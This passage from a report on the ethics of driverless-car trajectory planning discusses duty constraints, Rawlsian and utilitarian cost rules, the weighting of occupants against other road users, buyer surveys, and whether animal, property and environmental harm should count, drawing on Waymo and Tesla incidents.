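A planner can also treat some duties as hard limits and use costs only for the choices that remain. Thornton, Pan, Gerdes and colleagues combined the two in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017) and concluded that duties alone were not enough. According to the summary in Geisslinger's thesis, duties can set the constraints on the car's motion and consequences can set its costs, while the vehicle's role helps to determine the settings. For example, an ambulance may have good reason to run a red light when a taxi doesn't.

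In the pedestrian example, a duty not to steer danger towards someone uninvolved would rule out option 3, and the car would then take option 2 under the least-total rule. The duty seems to capture what is troubling about option 3 better than the equality term does, because the cyclist would object that the car steered danger towards her to save someone else, not that her risk differed from the pedestrian's.

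Thomson's later work gives this duty some support. Hölzer notes that she eventually abandoned her view that the bystander may turn the trolley. Applied to a car, her later position would rule out swerving towards another person. However, an absolute duty would also forbid a swerve that saved the pedestrian from near-certain injury but created a one-in-a-million risk to a cyclist. Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, think it may be reasonable to accept a minimal chance of harming one person to save another with certainty. The duty would then need a threshold, such as a maximum risk that the car may impose on someone uninvolved.

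Hard limits also need a fallback for when no trajectory satisfies them all. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) warns that software may order the car to stop when its rules conflict, even where stopping is a poor choice. The Munich planner avoids this by moving down to the next level when it finds no valid trajectory. A designer could handle duties the same way, so that a car that had to break a duty would break the least important one.

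### Leben's rule for the worst-off person

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed giving priority to the worst-off. For each possible action, his rule finds the lowest chance of survival that anyone would have, then chooses the action for which that chance is highest. The rule draws on Rawls's idea that fair rules are those people would accept without knowing which position they would occupy. On this view, someone who might turn out to be the cyclist, the pedestrian or the occupant would want to guard against the worst position.

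In the pedestrian example, suppose again that serious injuries would be fatal one time in five for the pedestrian or cyclist and one time in twenty for the occupant. Once the chance of a collision is included, the lowest chance of survival is 95.2% in option 1, 99.1% in option 2 and 97.6% in option 3, so the car chooses option 2. If the rule is applied only to survival after a collision, the figures are 92%, 94% and 88%, and the car still chooses option 2.

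The philosopher Geoff Keeling argued against the proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The thesis records two objections to Leben's rule, one of which is that it gives undue weight to the worst-off person. Suppose one action leaves one person with a 98% chance of survival and nine others safe, while another leaves all ten with a 98.1% chance. Leben's rule chooses the second because it improves the worst-off person's chance by 0.1 percentage points, even though it endangers the nine others and raises the expected number of deaths from 0.02 to 0.19.

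The other objection is that the rule accounts for the chance of surviving a collision but not the chance of having one. A designer can fix this by using each person's overall chance of survival, as in the first calculation above. That doesn't help with the ten people, whose figures already include the chance of a collision. The Munich planner reduces the problem by making worst harm only one term among several, but that term leaves out the probability of a collision completely. It would be better to use the highest individual risk instead of the highest harm value. In the pedestrian example, those risks are 0.240, 0.100 and 0.120, so the car would still choose option 2, and a one-in-a-billion collision would no longer affect the result.

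Imagining that one could be anybody doesn't necessarily lead to Leben's rule, either. A person with an equal chance of being the pedestrian, the occupant or the cyclist might want the lowest overall chance of serious injury. That chance is about 4.8% in option 2 and 4.5% in option 3, so this person would choose option 3, which is also the right choice under the least-total rule.

### Whether the principles belong together

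In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the Munich planner for taking its principles out of context and combining them even though they can conflict. Medical ethicists have had a similar dispute for decades, and Kirchmair and Paulo cite books by both sides. Bernard Gert and colleagues criticised the well-known approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which guides doctors with four principles and has no single theory behind them.

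Rawls wanted the basic institutions of a society to favour its worst-off members, and he offered his theory as an alternative to utilitarianism. The worst-harm term in the Munich formula applies a principle that bears his name to two seconds of driving, and the formula adds this term to a utilitarian sum. Rawls's arguments about institutions don't automatically justify either step.

In his thesis, Geisslinger chose the principles from ways of distributing money, organs and other goods. He kept those that fitted the law and official guidelines and could be written as a formula. He rejected pure egoism and pure altruism because a fair rule shouldn't depend on which road user is the driverless car. He rejected choosing at random because the car would sometimes knowingly take a worse trajectory. He presents the result as an engineer's first proposal and doesn't claim the list is complete.

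Poszler and colleagues accept that conflicts will arise when a car follows several theories, but argue that a mixture can prevent the unfair results of relying on one. They say people can settle the conflicts by accepting trade-offs, ranking the principles or giving them weights. This is enough for the software, which needs only a number, but it gives the cyclist no reason why equality should have a weight of 0.12 rather than 0.5. With a different weight, the car might have swerved the other way.

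Suryana and colleagues report similar complaints that such planners don't make clear how their designers select principles or resolve conflicts. Their method lowers the score when some people's interests have much more weight than others', and reduces it to zero if anyone's interests have no weight. This can help a designer notice lopsided weights, but it cannot change which trajectory comes first, because any given set of weights multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number.

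A designer could avoid some of these conflicts by using fewer principles and giving each a clear purpose. The planner could minimise total risk, subject to a limit on how much risk it may shift onto someone uninvolved. In the pedestrian example, a limit of 0.05 would exclude option 3, and the car would choose option 2 without an equality or worst-harm term. The designer would still have to defend that figure, but could explain its purpose to the cyclist.

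## Setting the balance between occupants and people outside

A planner that minimises total risk gives everyone's risk the same weight, whether they are inside the car or not. Some people think the occupant should count for more because she is the customer, while others think she should count for less because she wanted the trip. They disagree about the value of w, the weight a cost function gives to the occupant's risk when everyone else's risk has a weight of 1.

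### Reasons to favour the occupant

A company that sells a car or a ride has some duty to the customer. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) write in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that a passenger may see the car as acting for her, and may therefore expect it to protect her and her family. Few people would condemn a driver who swerved to save her own child. But a taxi driver's duty to give his passengers a safe journey doesn't entitle him to mount a crowded pavement to spare them a collision. Evans and colleagues treat being the passenger as one consideration among several.

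Giving the occupant extra weight because the car has more control over what happens to her would count the same fact twice. The car's makers know how strong the bodywork around her is, whereas a pedestrian may jump clear or step the wrong way. The Daimler executive whose remarks caused an outcry in 2016 reasoned similarly that if the car can be sure of saving one person, it should save that one. But if the car can almost certainly protect the occupant and only possibly protect the pedestrian, the risk estimates already reflect that difference.

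The commercial argument also has a moral version, which makes it harder to dismiss. If people refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving themselves, and the resulting crashes may kill more people than a fairer setting would have saved.

### Reasons to favour people outside

The occupant chose the trip and benefits from it, unlike a pedestrian whom the car hits. Similar reasoning lies behind laws that make whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, mention a related argument for giving cyclists extra protection because they impose less risk on other road users.

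This argument is strongest for someone on the pavement and weaker for the driver of another car, who also chose to travel and endangers people. Some occupants did not choose freely, such as a child or a blind person with no other way to reach a hospital.

Pedestrians and cyclists also have no car body to protect them, but the harm values already include this, so it is a poor reason to give them extra weight. Extra weight makes sense if the designer thinks the harm values understate the difference. The values may well understate it, because the Munich scale doesn't reflect that a pedestrian's serious injuries may be more likely to be fatal than an occupant's.

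### Counting everyone equally

Once the estimates include how much control the car has over what happens to each person and how unprotected each person is, the natural starting point is to give occupants and people outside equal weight. Anyone who wants a different weight has to explain what the estimates leave out. Each person would count equally, so three occupants would count three times as much as one. People could still face different risks, because the car would protect a cyclist at a lone occupant's expense whenever that reduced the cyclist's risk by more than it raised the occupant's.

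The EU's ban on ranking people outside the car below its occupants supports the same conclusion, because it seems to rule out any w above 1 when lives are at stake. A designer in Europe can therefore defend a w of 1, or perhaps somewhat less.

Krügel and Uhl point to a series of Google and Waymo patents in which the car adds up the risks of each action, including risks to pedestrians. The patents do not specify who decides how large each harm is. They show that the company has considered risks to people outside the car, but not what weights its cars use.

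### Changing the occupant's weight in the example

With the occupant's risk multiplied by w, the totals in the pedestrian example are:

- option 1 (brake in lane): 0.240 + 0.006w
- option 2 (swerve into the parked vehicle): 0.045 + 0.100w
- option 3 (swerve towards the cyclist): 0.126 + 0.010w

| w | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.095 | 0.131 | Option 2 |
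| 1 | 0.246 | 0.145 | 0.136 | Option 3 |
| 5 | 0.270 | 0.545 | 0.176 | Option 3 |
| 30 | 0.420 | 3.045 | 0.426 | Option 1 |

Option 2 has the lowest total when w, the weight on the occupant's risk, is below 0.9. Option 3 has the lowest total from 0.9 to 28.5, and option 1 does above that. Equal weight (w = 1) is just above the first threshold, so discounting the occupant's risk by 15% changes the choice from steering towards the cyclist (option 3) to hitting the parked vehicle (option 2). European rules appear to allow both weightings.

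The car makes the same choice across a wide range of occupant weights above 0.9. A car that gives its occupant the same weight as the cyclist and a car that gives her 25 times as much would both swerve towards the cyclist, so an investigator could not tell from this one event which weight a car used.

Moving from option 2 to option 3 lowers the occupant's risk by 0.090 and the pedestrian's by 0.039, but raises the cyclist's from 0 to 0.120. Treating "people outside" as a single group hides this conflict between the pedestrian and the cyclist.

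The switching points depend on the invented numbers. If the probability of hitting the cyclist is 0.22 instead of 0.20, the lower switching point moves from 0.9 to 1.03. The upper one depends on a difference of only 0.004 in the occupant's risk between options 1 and 3, and lowering her harm value in option 3 from 0.04 to 0.03 moves it from 28.5 to 76. Whatever the numbers, if the other weights are fixed, raising w can only move the choice towards trajectories that are safer for the occupant, and the choice changes in jumps.

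Adding the limit of 0.05 on risk shifted onto someone uninvolved would exclude option 3 and make w matter more. The car would then switch from option 2 to option 1 when w reaches about 2.1. This assumes that the limit doesn't protect the occupant. If it did, it would also exclude option 2, because swerving into the parked vehicle raises her risk by 0.094 compared with braking. The car would then have to brake in its lane and would probably hit the pedestrian.

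### What people approve of and what they would buy

The best-known evidence about buyers comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016. The paper reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States, each paid 25 cents.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The median answer for how to program cars was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

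The third survey asked people to imagine themselves in the car with somebody else, such as a family member. Sacrificing both of them still scored above the midpoint for morality. But when people imagined a family member beside them, their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

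Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want everyone else to have the car that minimises deaths but are tempted to buy the one that protects its occupants. A law could remove the temptation, but in their fifth survey average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice of occupants was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. They warn that such a law could increase deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

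Deaths were certain in these scenarios, so we can infer little from them about whether a buyer would accept a slightly higher risk when her car passes a cyclist. The questions were also about buying, whereas most people who use driverless cars in 2026 hail them. A robotaxi passenger compares prices and waiting times, and may never learn how the operator weighs her safety. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that they had measured opinion at the very start of a public debate, and that opinion might change.

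### Later surveys

Later researchers found the gap between approving and buying in some conditions and not in others.

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik attributed the mismatch between people's moral judgments and their buying choices to the original scenarios, which put people only in the passenger's seat. They told some participants that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. These participants' buying choices matched their moral judgments, and both favoured saving more lives. This is good evidence that the way the question is asked matters, but it may not predict sales, because a buyer choosing the setting for her own car will usually be inside it when it crashes, and the pedestrians it endangers will nearly always be other people.

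Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In Britain, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives, and 46% would choose that setting for themselves. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 57% would buy such a car. These gaps between what people wanted for all cars and for their own were much smaller than in the American surveys. But when people imagined a young relative who often rode in the car, the share who would buy one that saved its occupants rose to 57% in Britain and 40% in Japan. When the relative was often a pedestrian, 50% in Britain and 74% in Japan chose the car that saved pedestrians.

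Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China. About 42% said they would buy a car that always protected its owner, and 44% said they would buy one that minimised deaths. Far more, 77%, would buy a hybrid that protected the owner whenever she was at risk and saved the larger group when only pedestrians were at risk. When the owner's safety conflicts with that of pedestrians, the hybrid does the same thing as the car that always protected its owner. The hybrid may have been more popular because of its rule for pedestrians, because its description sounded more balanced, or because everyone saw it last.

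Krügel and Uhl tested small risks instead of certain deaths. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a driverless car between two other vehicles and let them slide it left or right through 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, but on average people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. They moved it about as far when they imagined riding in it, even though this raised their own risk. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted trend puts the car about eight positions off centre.

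In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the car, so confusion probably doesn't explain the result. But people lose nothing by being generous in an online survey, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose money when their car crashes.

Together these surveys weaken the claim that nobody would buy a car that weighs harm to people outside it. Buyers are most averse to such a car when it would certainly kill them or their family, and that situation rarely arises with a planner that distributes small risks.

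### A dial for each user or one setting for everyone

If people disagree about w, one answer is to let each user choose it, as Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). The dial they describe runs from altruist, which favours other people, through impartial to egoist, which favours the occupants. The car would combine the user's setting with the probability of harm to each person, so the dial would in effect set w. Responsibility for the choice would also move from the manufacturer to the user.

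Takaguchi and colleagues favour offering a choice of settings, at least at first, because they expect this to attract the most buyers. In Britain, 74% of respondents said they were likely to buy a driverless car when the question left the setting open. When every car had to have the same setting, only 47% said they were likely to buy one, even with the most popular setting. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60%.

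Those comparisons don't quite test a dial, because the first question didn't mention a choice of settings. Better evidence is that 77% of the British participants and 79% of the Japanese would buy a car under at least one of the three settings. But they were imagining that every car had the same setting. With a dial, a buyer who wanted all cars to save pedestrians would share the road with cars that were not set to do so.

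Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue the opposite in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They say that free choice creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the egoist setting lowers an owner's yearly risk of death by one in a million but adds a total of three in a million to other people's. Each owner gains by choosing it, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it and the harm is spread evenly, each person's risk rises by a net two in a million. A compulsory setting that minimises total harm would be better for all of them.

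The prisoner's dilemma argument for a compulsory setting assumes that people choose selfishly. But in Takaguchi and colleagues' survey, only 23% of the British participants and 16% of the Japanese picked the setting that saved occupants, before anyone mentioned their families. The argument also assumes that everybody is exposed to other people's cars to a similar degree. Someone who rides everywhere and rarely walks might do better if every car put its occupants first, while someone who never rides would gain nothing from being able to choose a setting and could lose a great deal. For people who never ride, the case for a compulsory setting is about fairness and doesn't depend on the prisoner's dilemma.

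It is harder to judge how much a compulsory setting would reduce the use of driverless cars. Suppose a region would have 100 road deaths a year if everyone drove themselves, 10 if everyone used driverless cars with a dial, and 9 if everyone used cars with the compulsory setting. If driverless cars with the dial do half the region's driving, 55 people die each year. The compulsory setting results in fewer deaths only if driverless cars still do more than about 49.5% of the driving. As long as people who give up driverless cars would drive themselves instead, a small loss of users can cancel the benefit of a fairer rule.

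This is a serious objection for cars that people own. It is much weaker for robotaxis, where a dial would be awkward anyway because strangers may share a car and riders would have to answer moral questions before each trip. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could let people choose at first, then require one setting after driverless cars have replaced most others. Governments could also limit the dial's range. The EU's ranking rule already seems to do this by excluding the dial's egoist half.

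### Giving each road user a claim

Evans and colleagues propose the Ethical Valence Theory for setting this balance. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse her injury would be. She also has a valence, a rank based on how acceptable the public finds it for the car to protect someone like her. The car uses a "moral profile" to turn claims and valences into a decision. The theory doesn't add up different people's claims, so many small harms cannot outweigh one grave one.

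The 2020 paper describes two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless that would put its occupants at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its occupants unless that would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A risk usually counts as severe if the change in speed in a collision gives a 10% chance of serious injury. For a pedestrian, that change is about 25 km/h.

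In the paper's worked example, a car carrying a child and two adults must hit another car, a child on foot or a wall. At 54 km/h, every collision is severe for the people involved, so the altruistic profile switches to protecting the occupants and runs over the child on foot, while the egoistic one hits the wall. At 27 km/h, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic one hits the child. The altruistic car therefore hits the child only at the speed more likely to kill her. Evans and colleagues accept that switching completely from one person's safety to another's may seem extreme, and say that many compromises are possible.

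In the report's pedestrian example, the limit that risk-averse altruism places on the occupant's risk would exclude option 2, because hitting the parked vehicle gives the occupant a 12.5% chance of serious injury. The car would then choose based on how it ranked the people outside, taking option 3 if the pedestrian ranked above the cyclist and option 1 if the ranking were reversed.

The sample ranking also uses age, which German and EU rules forbid when lives are at stake. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the German commission's objection and note that it might leave only the type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist, as a basis for ranking.

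The original theory applied only when every action led to a collision. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) extended it to all driving, such as passing a cyclist, by turning the valence into a weight. The planner multiplies the penalty for getting close to each road user by that weight, so the car slows down or leaves more room near someone whose claim is stronger than its passengers'. They also say that a passenger may feel she has a special claim because she owns or has rented the car, and that the car should not endanger people who had no part in creating the danger. The theory still doesn't supply the weights, which they want experts to set using research on what the public accepts.

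### Comparing selfish, altruistic and collective planning

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a simulation study from February 2026, compared three planners for driverless cars. The "egoistic" planner minimised risk from the car's point of view, the "altruistic" planner minimised risk from other road users' points of view, and the "collective" planner minimised the average of the two. Each also tried to follow its route at a target speed. The study used 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 from recorded motorway driving.

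At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two stopped to let it pass. Across all the scenarios, the collective car took on 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than the egoistic one, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3% lower. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show on their own that total risk fell, but the total with the collective car was equal to or lower than with the egoistic car. The collective car gave up little progress, travelling about 52 metres on average at the T-junctions, almost the same as the egoistic car.

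The altruistic planner had the highest total risk. Compared with the collective planner, it put the driverless car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. This is a practical argument against setting w close to zero, even for someone who thinks people outside the car should come first.

To calculate risk from another driver's point of view, the planner needed an assumption about what that driver expected the driverless car to do. The simulation assumed that everyone expected the car to follow its planned trajectory on average, with some uncertainty, although a real driver looking the other way might not expect that trajectory at all. The researchers set the uncertainty by hand at a low, moderate or high level, the same for everyone in a scenario, because there are almost no good models of what other people expect. In one merging scenario, the car sped up into a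 narrow gap when uncertainty was low and slowed down to use a larger gap when it was moderate or high.

The other vehicles never reacted to the driverless car, and the percentages describe the planner's risk estimates, not injuries in simulated crashes. The researchers also simplified how the speed of a collision affected its severity from each side. The results therefore mostly reflect differences in what road users can predict, rather than whether they have bodywork to protect them. The study compared an equal balance only with the two extremes, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether w should be 0.8 or 1.

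## Counting harm to animals, property and the environment

With the occupant's risk at half weight, the car in the pedestrian example swerves into the parked vehicle. The calculation so far gives the same totals whether that vehicle is a rusty hatchback or a van full of paint thinner. A designer who wants the difference to matter has to decide which harms the extra terms in the cost function cover and how much they weigh against injuries to people.

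### Damage from crashes and damage from driving

A crash can kill an animal, spill fuel or chemicals, or start a battery fire that gives off toxic smoke. Ordinary driving also harms the environment because it uses energy. The car's planning software can cause or prevent a spill in a fraction of a second, but most of the car's emissions depend on the vehicle, power supply and onboard computer that people chose long before the trip.

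In 2023, Soumya Sudhakar and colleagues described driverless cars as data centres on wheels. *The Magnificent Seven Challenges and Opportunities in Domain-Specific Accelerator Design* (2024) cites their prediction that a worldwide fleet might need more computing than traditional data centres do. It urges chip designers to consider the effects of manufacturing and of the number of chips in use, as well as each chip's performance.

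*S-RAF* (2024) estimates the emissions from running the driving software by multiplying the energy the computer uses by the carbon intensity of the local grid, the average amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a fleet covers four million miles a week, about as many as Waymo's, at an average of 15 mph. If each computer draws 1 kilowatt and the grid emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, the computers account for about 107 tonnes of carbon dioxide a week. If the cars also use 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile to move, that adds 480 tonnes. The power and grid figures are assumptions, but they show that computing can be a noticeable share of the fleet's emissions.

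The planner can do very little about that share. The computer draws roughly the same power whichever trajectory the car follows, so a term for it would add nearly the same amount to every score. During a ten-second wait behind a cyclist, the computer would use about 3 watt-hours, which would emit about a gram of carbon dioxide. Engineers can save far more by choosing efficient chips and smaller neural networks. The trajectory does affect how much energy the motor uses, and a small penalty for wasteful acceleration fits with the penalties for discomfort and delay.

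The Delft interviews with 18 experts gave a similar result. In the summary table of *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), only one expert gives emissions as a reason for how a car behaves. That expert wanted smoother traffic with less stopping and starting. None of the experts connected emissions with a particular manoeuvre.

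People care about emissions when they judge a whole transport system. Overakker (2017), in *The Social Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems*, asked a representative sample of 510 Dutch adults to vote for or against automated driving in twelve imagined futures. The futures differed in emissions, travel time, road deaths and other respects. Deaths caused by automated vehicles influenced the votes most and travel time least, but the differences were modest. The votes were about whether to introduce the cars, so a designer can't use them to work out how many grams of carbon dioxide justify a closer pass.

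### What safety standards count as harm

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, advises the committees that write safety standards. It defines harm to include injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. IADC's *Harm*, an entry in the drilling industry's online lexicon, reproduces this definition. The 1999 definition, which Electropedia's *harm* (2013) preserves, began with "physical injury". The 2014 edition dropped "physical", which leaves more room for psychological harm.

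ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers only harm to people. Engineers who use it rate each possible malfunction partly by how badly it could hurt someone. If a malfunction could damage only property, they can put it in the lowest severity class, and the standard then sets no safety integrity level for it.

ISO 26262 and Guide 51 don't contradict each other. A note on Guide 51's scope allows a standard to cover people only, people and property, or people, property and the environment (ISO/IEC, 2014). The offshore oil industry's standard on major accidents, ISO 17776, uses the broad definition of harm. Carmakers chose the narrow one, so a company could follow ISO 26262 in full without considering whether a fault would make its cars hit animals.

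ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a planner that ignores animals may be working exactly as its makers intended. A broader definition of harm in the standard would therefore not give designers a weight for harm to animals, property or the environment.

### Collisions with animals

In late October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo's crash report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, appears to describe the same event. Passengers had just boarded. A pedestrian crouched near the front of the car, partly in the road, and seemed to reach for a cat. The cat moved further under the car and the pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement. The car then pulled away, and its right rear tyre hit the cat.

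Waiting would have delayed the passengers by a few seconds and put nobody at risk, so even a tiny weight on the cat's life would have been enough to keep the car still. But the weight would only have helped if the software had registered that the cat was there. The software probably failed to keep track of something that had gone out of sight, or to work out why someone was crouching in front of the car, and the same failure could kill a toddler.

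The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025) counts the cat's death as harm and classifies it as an incident, while acknowledging that the victim was an animal.

Five weeks later, a Waymo car hit a dog in the same city. Waymo called it "a small, unleashed dog" and said the company was "dedicated to learning from this situation", according to The Independent's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reported that the dog's injuries were so severe that a vet had to put it down. The federal NHTSA record that seems to match gives the car's speed as 20 mph. Its summary reads "Property Damage. No Injured Reported", although the text below says the animal was injured.

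Waymo's software responds to animals it detects. Waymo reported to NHTSA that in May 2026 one of its cars slowed for a domestic animal that ran into a Los Angeles intersection, but still hit it. According to another NHTSA report, a dog came out from between two parked cars in San Francisco the next month. The Waymo car slowed and moved left, and the dog ran into its front right side. The dog's leash ended up under a tyre. A dog trailing a leash may have an owner running after it, so caution around the dog can also protect a person.

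In a September 2025 collision in Austin recorded by NHTSA, a cat also came out from behind a parked vehicle. The girl in Santa Monica ran out from behind an SUV. Driving more slowly past parked or queuing vehicles would protect both animals and children, and a planner could justify it by the risk to children alone.

It is hard to tell whether Waymo's cars hit more or fewer animals than human drivers do. No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counted at least 14 animal collisions and five deaths between mid-2021 and late 2025, and the group asked for legislation. If the count relied on first reports, it would not include the dog's later death. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (Guzman, 2023) reported one of the earlier deaths, that of a small dog near a homeless encampment, in June 2023. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but that total runs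 to June 2026, so dividing 14 by it would understate the collision rate.

The data for human drivers are even worse. San Francisco doesn't count the animals that cars kill. A spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency put the number in the hundreds each year, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. She said the agency's cooler held 12 cats thought to be recent victims of cars, none of which seemed to have made the news. Nobody can calculate a rate for comparison from these numbers without knowing the miles driven and how many dead animals go unreported.

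### Tesla's grey kittens

A company can also protect animals by restricting when its cars run. In October 2026, Tesla extended the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the main remaining problem at night was "grey kittens on grey tarmac". This is a well-known weakness of cameras, which need light and contrast (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Lidar supplies its own light. Waymo's newest cars carry four lidars and six radars and run around the clock (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*).

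If Musk's explanation is right, Tesla is giving up evening fares partly to protect pets, which gives animals weight without assigning them a number in a cost function. But cameras that miss a kitten may also miss other dark objects on the road, so the restriction may protect people too. A week later, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*). Better night sensors would probably not have saved KitKat, which was underneath the car.

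### Braking or swerving for an animal

Driving instructors commonly tell people to brake in their lane for an animal rather than swerve, because swerving can lead to a deadlier crash. In May 2026, a deer ran in front of a Waymo car in Burlingame, California, and the car hit it at 48 mph (77 km/h), according to NHTSA. If the car weighed 2,200 kg and the deer 70 kg, the car's speed changed by about 1.5 mph under the Munich formula. If the car had swerved into a tree at 48 mph, its speed would have changed by the full 48 mph. On the simple curve for front-seat deaths described earlier, the chance of death is 21% for hitting the tree and practically zero for hitting the deer.

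The formula greatly understates the danger from a tall animal such as a moose, which can slide over the bonnet and through the windscreen. For most animals, though, swerving is more dangerous to the occupant than hitting the animal if there is even a small chance that the car will hit something solid.

Hard braking has its own risks, such as throwing an unbelted passenger forward. The Burlingame passenger wasn't wearing a seat belt, and neither were the passengers in the car that ran over the cat in San Francisco. A planner with access to the seat-belt sensor could take this risk into account.

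Take the dog that runs out in front of a car with a van close behind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hard braking cuts the dog's chance of being killed from 0.9 to 0.3 and adds 0.002 to the combined risk of the people in both vehicles. If the worst human harm has a value of 1 and the dog's death has a value of d, the car should brake hard when 0.6d is more than 0.002, which means d is more than 1/300. If the van is closer and braking adds 0.01 to the people's risk, the threshold rises to 1/60.

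A car that gave people strict priority would never brake for a dog if braking added any risk to people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious injury. Few people would drive like this. Drivers brake for dogs because they treat some risks to themselves as too small to matter. To brake in the same situations, a planner needs either to give animals a small weight or to ignore very small risks to people.

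### Why an animal should count at all

The most direct argument for counting harm to animals is that they can suffer. Bentham thought that the ability to suffer, not the ability to reason or talk, determined whether a creature's interests counted. On that view, a stray cat matters as much as a pet cat, and a fox may matter as much as either.

Another argument is that pets deserve extra weight because people are attached to them and grieve when they die. KitKat's neighbours built a memorial of flowers and candy. This grief is a harm to people, although the Munich harm value leaves it out because it measures physical injury. The argument gives foxes no extra weight, and it would make a dog's value depend on whether anybody would miss it, which a planner can't know. A collar would be poor evidence, and the camera may not detect one in the dark.

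Treating animals as property gives the strangest results. The market price of an ordinary cat is close to zero, so a planner that used it would protect a garden fence over a cat. An animal's capacity to suffer seems the best basis for weighting harm to it, since this explains why a living animal differs from a fence of the same price.

Even someone who accepts that argument has practical reasons to keep the weight given to animals low. Software that brakes hard for every possible animal will also brake for plastic bags and pigeons, and the people behind may not stop in time. Reed and colleagues noted that automated vehicles are already struck from behind at a higher rate. With a low weight, the car will still wait for a cat or slow down for a dog when it can do so safely.

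### Asking people what should count

Researchers at Utrecht University and the Dutch research organisation TNO have tried to list everything a driverless car should weigh, and then to assign numbers to it. They use augmented utilitarianism, which scores outcomes as utilitarianism does, but the score can also depend on who acts and what kind of act it is. The approach describes what a society values without claiming that those values are correct. Gros's dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), adds a feedback loop through which people would revise the scores as their values change.

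The scores go into an "ethical goal function", the same term that Reed and colleagues used for a publicly defined formula. In its simplest form, it is a weighted sum:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u is the score for one factor, such as physical harm or legality, and each w is that factor's weight. U works like a cost function with the sign reversed, so the car chooses the option with the highest U.

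Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) started the list in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* from medical ethics, which also deals with choices about whom to save. They recruited 100 participants on campus, all under 35. The participants read pairs of traffic scenarios, one life-threatening and one ordinary, and rated how relevant each item on the list was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

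Physical harm ranked first in both kinds of scenario, averaging 4.61 in life-threatening ones and 3.91 in the others. The biggest change was for damage to the car itself, which the researchers call self-preservation and which averaged 2.01 in life-threatening scenarios and 3.80 in the others. Obeying traffic law also mattered less in life-threatening scenarios, at 2.42 against 3.07. People's social status ranked last in both.

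About half the participants thought the list was incomplete. The most common suggestion was to consider the car's surroundings, such as whether it was in a city or on an empty country road, and what a crash would do to them. The researchers turned this into a new item, environmental harm, which covers damage to nature, animals and other property. Other participants suggested energy efficiency, which the researchers added under the car's running costs. Their list therefore separates crash damage from the effects of ordinary driving.

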